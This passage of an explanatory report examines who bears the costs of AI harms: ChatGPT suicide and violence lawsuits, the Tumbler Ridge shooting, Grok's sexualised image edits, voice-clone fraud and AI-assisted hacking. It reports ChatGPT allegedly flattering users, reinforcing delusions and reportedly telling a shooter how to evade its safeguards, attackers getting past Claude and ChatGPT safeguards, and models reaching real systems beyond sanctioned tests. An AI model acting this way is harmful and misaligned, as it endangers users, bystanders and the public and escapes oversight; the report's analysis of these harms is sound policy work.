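Minors seem likely to be at greater risk, but lawsuits are poor evidence of how much greater. The lawyers who asked the California court to combine the cases described eight of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Two of the eight cases involved minors, and three of the five people who died were adults.

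As with the incident records, those shares mean little without the number of users in each group. If 10% of ChatGPT's users were minors, minors would be three times as likely as adults to appear in these cases, but if 25% were minors, the two groups would be equally likely to appear. Eight cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they are not a random sample. Parents of a dead child may be more willing to sue than the relatives of an adult, and lawyers may prefer cases that are likely to move a jury.

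People with mental illness are more likely to go through a crisis whether or not they use a chatbot, so a high rate of crisis among them would not by itself show that ChatGPT contributed. Researchers would have to compare people with similar illnesses who use it to different degrees or not at all. The individual cases are mixed. The Californian plaintiff had bipolar disorder, but Mathias Habib's family says he had no history of illness. OpenAI could help by breaking down its weekly rates by age, which it did not do when it published them.

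OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But an average can hide the users most at risk. If 99% of teenage users spent 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

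### The lawsuits by eight states

On the day Habib's family sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and they also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They claim OpenAI made the chatbot flattering and seemingly compassionate to keep people using it. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks.

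The states are suing under consumer protection law and also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They also want limits on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves, which goes well beyond teenagers' safety. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections are better than those of many competitors and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

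Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but concern about chatbots extends to both parties. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over safety claims and risks to the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and Texas has also sued.

A state that sues over deception mainly has to show that the company misled people. It may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so even a complete victory for the states could leave unresolved whether it did.

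### Do users accept the risk?

Someone could object that users accept ChatGPT's risks, much as skiers accept theirs, because they choose to use it and benefit from it. The objection has some force for adults and ordinary mistakes. Someone who asks for tax advice can be expected to know that chatbots make errors, can check the answer, and gets help that might otherwise cost hundreds of dollars. Stricter safeguards would also affect the vast majority of users, who show no sign of crisis in a given week.

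The argument that users accept the risk is much weaker for the cases above, because accepting a risk requires knowing about it. OpenAI did not publish its estimates of users in crisis until six months after Adam Raine died. The states also allege that the company's public assurances were misleading. Before the states sued, a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked AI companies to do more for users who "may not realize the dangers", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

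OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian, so a minor's own agreement is not enough. But parents can only weigh the risks they know about. A parent who allows a study aid has not obviously agreed to months of private conversation about whether life is worth living. Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, accepts that AI will help cure cancer but says that "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old". He leaves out the help with schoolwork that many teenagers get, but he is right that society's gains from AI do not compensate the child who takes the risk.

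Adults may also be unable to see the danger while they are in it. A person with a delusion does not recognise it as one, and a chatbot that agrees with her removes a reason to doubt it. Even experts reviewing such conversations find them hard to judge. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular answers were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Consent is more meaningful when people give it before a crisis. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support. A user with bipolar disorder could set it up while she is well. It would not protect people who never expected to need it, and Mathias Habib's family says he was one of them.

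## What happens to people harmed through someone else's use?

Parental controls and trusted contacts are meant to protect the chatbot's user, and they do little for people the user attacks, defrauds or depicts in fake nude photographs. These people can't change the settings, read the conversation or protect themselves by quitting the product, and they often learn of the danger only after the harm. The best-documented case is the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where OpenAI had a warning eight months in advance.

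### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company's reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a police report (O'Leary, 2026).

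The victims' lawyers, however, claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the authorities released her name. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, a staff member and then herself. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), the five students were aged 11 to 13.

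OpenAI had several safeguards in place, and they had different results.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged the first account eight months before the attack |
| Human review | Led to a ban but no police report |
| Account ban | Closed the first account, but Van Rootselaar opened another |
| Detection of returning users | Missed the second account until after the attack |
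| ChatGPT's trained responses | In dispute, because OpenAI has fought to keep the conversations secret |

Only the automated detection clearly worked. The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but could not make Van Rootselaar less dangerous to the people around her. It may also have left the company knowing less about her, since she continued on another account that nobody there had connected to her.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for telling the police. O'Leary wrote that a user can now meet them without ever mentioning a target, a method or a time, and that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised to set up a direct line to Canadian police and to regularly review the thresholds at which its automated systems raise an alarm. With these changes, OpenAI comes close to admitting that the old threshold was too high. It is still unclear whether a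 report would have saved anyone, although British Columbia's lawyers argue that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, could have prevented the killings.

### The apology and the failed mediation

Altman's apology reached the town on 24 April, a month after he promised it to the mayor and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. In the letter, reproduced in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he promised to work with governments on preventing another such attack but did not mention compensation. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived a gunshot wound to the head, called it "empty, soulless" in a statement quoted by CFJC Today.

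The two sides then tried mediation, but it failed. Eby said in September that OpenAI had walked away, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that week that the company would "continue to engage in good faith" with the litigation. But Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026) that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm.

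### Who is suing, and for what

Edmonds sued first, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). In April, she and other families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. On 2 September, people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more. British Columbia sued on 21 September. By November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district.

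The newer lawsuits cover harms that a count of the dead and wounded leaves out. Jeong, the Korean lawyer whose column describes the case, notes that the September suits include claims for the psychological injury of living through the shooting. The province is suing to make OpenAI help pay for recovery, including a new school to replace the one it began to demolish over the summer. Until a court orders OpenAI to pay, or the company settles, the taxpayers of British Columbia bear that cost. According to Jeong, the province also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

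The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI was negligent in not calling the police, and that ChatGPT, particularly the GPT-4o model, was a defective product because its design led it to accept and reinforce violent thoughts when it should have discouraged them. To prevent similar harm, OpenAI mainly needs a better rule for calling the police if the first argument is right, and a better model if the second is.

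The September complaints also allege that OpenAI's public relations side overruled its safety team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. Kwon called the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false" and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. The allegation is made "on information and belief", which means that those making it believe it but do not know it first-hand. Internal records could settle the matter, but until they are public it would be a mistake to rely on either version.

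### California or British Columbia?

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. In the motions quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company contended that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools. It added that the witnesses and records are in the province, where a court could more easily compel people to give evidence. In its view, the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there.

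The families replied that nearly everyone who worked on the review of Van Rootselaar's account was in California. British Columbia agrees. Asked why the province had sued in the United States, Sharma said that OpenAI had made its decision there, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

Both sides have a point, because the case involves two sets of facts. A court needs OpenAI's employees and their messages to find out why the company did not call the police. It needs the police, and perhaps the people who knew Van Rootselaar, to find out whether a call would have made any difference. But OpenAI's appeal to the province's interests is hard to accept when the provincial government would rather have the case heard in San Francisco.

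The choice of court also matters because it could affect how much money the families receive. Their Canadian law firm, Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, said they chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The firm put the largest award of punitive damages in Canadian history at $1.5 million, Darpan Magazine (2026) reported. Punitive damages punish a defendant and are added to compensation. Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, said they would probably seek more than US$1 billion, according to CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). Split evenly among the seven April suits, that would be about US$143 million each, roughly a hundred times the Canadian record. The families may be awarded less than they seek, and the total would include compensation as well as punitive damages. Even so, the gap is large enough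 that a ruling on location could decide most of what they receive. The families also argue that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reported.

In November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. They argue that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech, as it does books and video games, and that they had no legal duty to warn the police about a user.

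### Who can see the conversations?

People harmed by a stranger who used a chatbot have no copy of the conversations, whereas the parents of a child who dies after talking to one may find them on the child's phone. In this case, the evidence was held by OpenAI, the company the victims blame. OpenAI refused to give Van Rootselaar's chats to the province. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the company, ordered it to hand over certain documents, and OpenAI challenged that order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company was entitled to challenge the order, but only weeks earlier it had told the Californian court that evidence would be easier to obtain in British Columbia.

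On 3 December 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chats be released on 8 December. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had opposed the release, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that in the month or more that the question was open, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT. Conversations about making weapons will stay out of the public release at the plaintiffs' request.

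The order does not decide who was at fault, but Corley described ChatGPT's replies to a person "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the dispute. If the chats confirm this description, Van Rootselaar was also a user whom the safeguards for people in crisis should have protected, and the same failure left both her and her victims unprotected.

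Some of the chats may already be public. *Mother Jones* reported this autumn that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and had told her how to get around its safeguards. The second of the magazine's two articles relied on unnamed sources. If the full record confirms these reports, OpenAI's failure was much larger than not making a phone call, because the model's training had also failed.

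### Would reporting more users make people safer?

The obvious objection to OpenAI reporting many more users is that most people who talk about violence with a chatbot will never attack anyone. They may be writing a thriller, venting about an ex-husband or describing thoughts that frighten them. A report can bring armed police to the door of someone in a mental health crisis. It also gives the state a private conversation, which is more dangerous in some countries than in others.

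False alarms build up quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers examine 100,000 flagged accounts a year and 20 belong to people who will attack someone.

| Rule for reporting | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 16 | 4,984 |

Under the loose rule, OpenAI reports eight more attackers and 4,792 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 599 for each extra attacker. If police stopped half of those eight, that would be 1,198 harmless people reported for each attack prevented. Whether that is justified depends mostly on what happens after a report. A short visit from a trained officer does little harm compared with a school shooting, but if the visits are violent, or stay on people's records for years, the harm could be far too great. People who expect to be reported may also stop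 mentioning violent thoughts to ChatGPT, and OpenAI would then lose both the warning and the chance to direct them to help.

A looser rule therefore moves some of the risk from bystanders to users. That can be fair because bystanders did nothing to create it, but some users did nothing wrong either.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. It could report considerably more accounts like Van Rootselaar's without coming close to mass surveillance. But it hasn't published how many of its referrals turned out to be justified, and setting a sensible threshold for reporting requires that number.

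Companies also face legal risks whether or not they report a user to the police. Jeong explains that under Korean law, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to the police may have to prove that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger, while a company that stays silent may face a negligence claim. He adds that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may carry more responsibility than one that never looked, which gives companies a reason not to look. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He favours a legal requirement to report violent threats.

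Another remedy, demanded by a critic quoted in CFJC Today, is for ChatGPT to refuse to discuss violence at all. A refusal harms an innocent user much less than a police visit does. But a complete ban would turn away novelists, history students and people trying to leave a violent partner, and someone set on an attack could switch to another model.

### Other killings and threats

Tumbler Ridge is the largest of several cases in which people blame a chatbot for a user's violence against others. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was part of a plot against him. The case resembles the delusion cases described earlier, except that the belief was about another person, whom he killed.

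Jay Edelson's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says its own suits include the first wrongful death case to connect a chatbot with a homicide, the first case to allege that a chatbot helped plan a mass-casualty event, and the first over stalking. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University because the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

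Before the 30 new Tumbler Ridge suits, Bond had counted more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harm connected with chatbots, most of them about ChatGPT. One attack has therefore produced more lawsuits than all the others in that count, which is a good reason not to use the number of suits to measure how often chatbots contribute to violence.

### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, large numbers of users on the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results in public, where the women, their colleagues and their families could see them. The users' intent was clear from their requests, but the safeguard that should have stopped this was either missing or far too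 weak.

Two estimates of the scale appeared in January 2026. *The New York Times* found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million Grok had posted over 11 days were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

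| Estimate | Images posted | Sexualised | Share | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 4.4 million | 1.8 million | 41% | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 4.6 million | 3 million | 65% | 273,000 |

The newspaper's and the campaign group's figures are closer than they look, because the newspaper counted only women and meant its figure as a minimum, while the campaign group counted everyone. The estimate for children is based on about 100 sampled images. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging someone's age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

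Neither figure is a count of victims. The campaign group did not examine what users had asked for, so its total can include invented people and users who altered pictures of themselves. One woman may also appear in hundreds of images. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December. It found that 53% showed people wearing very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. The victims ranged from private individuals to politicians. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of herself.

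X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters tested this using photographs of its own reporters, who told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. In the first round, Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. Musk had warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but punishing them does not remove the images they have already made.

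Governments responded faster than they did to most other AI harms. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Grok was an easier target than most because the images were public, the company was known, and the same group of companies ran both the model and the network that spread its output.

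The European Union went further and amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It places a duty on the companies that offer such systems as well as on the people who use them. It will probably work best against large companies with European business to lose. Anonymous app makers are harder to find, and regulators can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on a home computer. The ban also does nothing about images already in circulation.

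### Fraud with copied voices and faces

Software can sometimes imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Criminals use these imitations to pose as a relative in trouble, a bank employee or a manager. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of senior colleagues. Neither Arup nor its employee had chosen to use the system used to deceive them.

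The FBI's annual report on internet crime gives the most useful official figures. For 2025, it recorded about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about US$893 million. These losses averaged about US$40,000 per complaint and made up roughly 4% of the nearly US$21 billion lost to all internet crime reported to the bureau that year. The AI figure includes frauds that don't rely on cloned voices or faces, such as investment scams that use AI-written messages. But it misses victims who never realised that a voice was fake or were too embarrassed to report the crime. The real losses from impersonation could therefore be higher or lower.

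In 2024, people aged 60 and over reported losing US$4.9 billion to internet crime, more than any other age group, out of a total of US$16.6 billion reported to the FBI. They often have more savings to steal, and scams in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble are aimed at them. But these figures cover every kind of internet crime, so they can't show that voice cloning harms older people most. Employees with access to company accounts are also targets, as in the Arup case.

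Nobody knows how much of this fraud involves frontier models. Criminals can clone a voice with a specialised product, and when Consumer Reports examined six of these in 2025, four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission. A general-purpose model might write the script, translate it or research the victim's family, while another program supplies the voice. Official figures do not separate losses by tool, and in many cases nobody could, because the victim hears only a voice on the phone. Frontier AI may account for some of the US$893 million, but the whole sum should not be attributed to it.

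What victims can do depends partly on whether they can identify the developer. The families in Tumbler Ridge know which company to sue, and the women in Grok's pictures could see its name on the post. A grandmother tricked by a cloned voice into sending her savings usually doesn't know who called her or which company's software they used, so she is unlikely ever to pursue the developer, even if it had no safeguards.

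## Who bears the cost when AI makes hacking easier?

When an attacker uses an AI model to break into a tax office or a hospital, the organisation loses control of its files or computers, and the taxpayers or patients who depend on it bear the loss. Unlike someone tricked by a cloned voice over the phone, most of these people have no contact with the attacker, and many never find out they were harmed. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it.

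### Three campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, documented two of these campaigns itself. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than US$500,000. The people whose health records were in the files had no say in whether the organisations paid, and even a payment could not assure them that the criminal had deleted every copy.

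In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. Spies don't demand a ransom, so the customers of a company they break into may never learn that anyone copied their data.

The third campaign, against the Mexican government, affected far more people. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an unknown person had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* lists the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute and three state governments among the victims. Latin Times adds Monterrey's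 water utility.

The reports differ on some basic facts. Claims Journal describes one user and about a month of activity, while Live Science describes a small group that attacked nine agencies over two and a half months. The Live Science account draws on a technical report from April, so it probably reflects further investigation. But both accounts come from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, so their agreement on the amount of data is not independent confirmation.

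The figure of 195 million also needs care, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. Mexico Business News says the figure covers "individuals and entities", which would include companies, and old or duplicate records could account for more of the excess. The amount of data stolen is at least consistent with the figure. If all 150 gigabytes were tax records, each record would take up about 770 bytes, enough for a name, an address, a taxpayer number and a few other details.

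Citizens' main loss was control over information that, unlike a password, they can't change, such as a date of birth. Live Science reports that the attackers took 15.5 million vehicle records with names and addresses. According to SOCRadar, a security company, the exposed data reportedly also included details tied to victims of domestic violence. For a woman hiding from a former partner, a leaked address could be more dangerous than fraud. Citizens also couldn't avoid the risk by choosing a tax authority with better security.

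Claude warned the user, Latin Times reports, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes hackers getting past the safeguards of both Claude and ChatGPT. The agencies' defences were also weak, with at least 20 security flaws that the attackers exploited. A skilled team might have managed the same theft without AI, though probably more slowly.

### What the newest models can do

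One of the models used in Mexico, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for a much harder one.

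*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier test networks, but it planted none in this one, so a model had to find a way in that the builders had missed.

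| OpenAI model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what could happen if an attacker got past the safeguards or obtained an equally able model that had none. In the formula from the first section, they are evidence about *h*, the chance that harm follows an attempt that gets through, but not about *q*, the share of attempts that get through. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

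Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this one network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results don't show how often it would break into others.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI applies this rating to a model that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating in November.

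The low cost may matter as much as the success rate, because it changes who is worth attacking. Suppose a small clinic would pay a ransom of $10,000 and one attack in 20 succeeds. An attack then earns the criminal $500 on average. That is far too little to justify $20,000 of an expert's time, but enough to make a profit on an attack that costs $168. A real criminal would have other expenses, such as getting past the safeguards and laundering the money. Still, cheaper attacks put at risk organisations that were once too small to be worth attacking.

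Even testing these abilities can expose people who never agreed to take part. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). AISI said its AI research system had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people", according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

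### Flaws that other people must fix

AI also creates work when nobody attacks. When a model finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), somebody has to check it, then write and test a fix, called a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch.

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the organizations that assign identifiers to vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 flaws, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before. They have left alone about 70 flaws for each one they exploit, and an IT department cannot know in advance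 which ones they will use.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and companies build it into their products. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic (2026) reports more fixes, and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) recorded the company's count from May.

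| Count | Fixed | Reported but not fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 97 | 1,499 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 629 | 4,458 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, from the ledger of 2 November | 217 | 4,866 | 4% |

The two November counts cover almost the same flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to its report, while VulnCheck relies on the status in the ledger. Anthropic's count is therefore the better guide to how many flaws remain open. Neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's models and fix without announcing it.

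By Anthropic's count, the share of flaws that had been fixed doubled between May and November, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day in that time. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

Checking the reports is slow as well. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports straight to projects that ask for them. This gets warnings out faster but moves the checking from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers.

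How much work that means varies a great deal. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used in many devices, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports. Poireault writes that 19 of them described no vulnerability and that Stenberg confirmed six as minor. By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports and spotted no false alarms. That maintainer, who wrote *Myths in R2Land* under the name pancake (2026), runs the project alone as a hobby, and the project's rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

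pancake's employer allowed a couple of weeks of working time for the repairs, and pancake fixed about 200 flaws in four days with the help of AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had more than 100 developers for 271 fixes, or fewer than three each. An employer less generous than pancake's would have left one person with 372 flaws to fix on evenings and weekends.

Anthropic sends suggested patches with its reports, but pancake often had to rework them because they treated a symptom or missed similar bugs nearby. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found the same weakness when they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models are better programmers, and pancake's 200 repairs show how much they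 can speed up the work, but somebody who knows the program still had to decide on the right repair.

Overloaded maintainers can also pass the risk on. KIberblick writes that, because of an "avalanche" of reports, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public since 26 October. This saves the maintainers from handling them confidentially, but attackers can now read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

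### Who can't keep up

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the ratings agency Moody's found in October that organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting.

A bank can pay for a team that works through the night, while a dental practice may have only one outside contractor who visits once a week. Hospitals have a different problem, because a patch can break a system that staff may be using and interrupt a patient's treatment. They have to test the patch first and find a time to restart the machine, and the flaw stays open until they do.

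NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The criticism is fair where managers saved money and hoped for the best. But when a hospital has put off replacing its computers, the patients whose operations are cancelled will have had no say in that choice. A small firm that spends too little on security also exposes its customers, who usually can't check its security before they hand over their details.

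### Early access for selected defenders

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations search for flaws with its Mythos model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it began with twelve large technology partners and later admitted about 150 more in over 15 countries. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also bringing Claude to the defenders of industrial systems through 11 specialist firms. OpenAI's similar programme, Project Daybreak, isn't only for large companies, as pancake had early access and used it to fix bugs in radare2 before Anthropic's reports arrived.

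However, most defenders are outside these programmes. The phrase "over 15 countries" does not identify the countries, but even if there were 20, more than 170 of the UN's 193 members would have no organisation in Glasswing. Britain has an additional advantage because AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the government can warn British organisations early.

Countries without a member still benefit in part. When Microsoft fixes Windows, users everywhere can install the update. But Microsoft won't fix a state government's custom-built tax portal, and such systems hold the records that citizens can't withdraw.

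OSS Scanner is free, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page restricts it to established, critical software and describes it as a service for projects "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since 300 more reports would not help a maintainer who can't handle the first 30. But it also means that the most overstretched projects get the least help, although attackers can scan the same public code without permission.

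Some restriction on access is unavoidable, because if Anthropic opened Mythos to every small business that asked, criminals would pose as small businesses. Developers could avoid that problem by offering labour instead of access, for example by paying engineers to write and test patches for projects that have only volunteers. The developer would then bear some of the cost that its discoveries create.

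The head start is also short. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's. If they do match them within seven months, maintainers working at this year's pace would by then have patched about 690 (15%) of the 4,458 open flaws in Anthropic's count.

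### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

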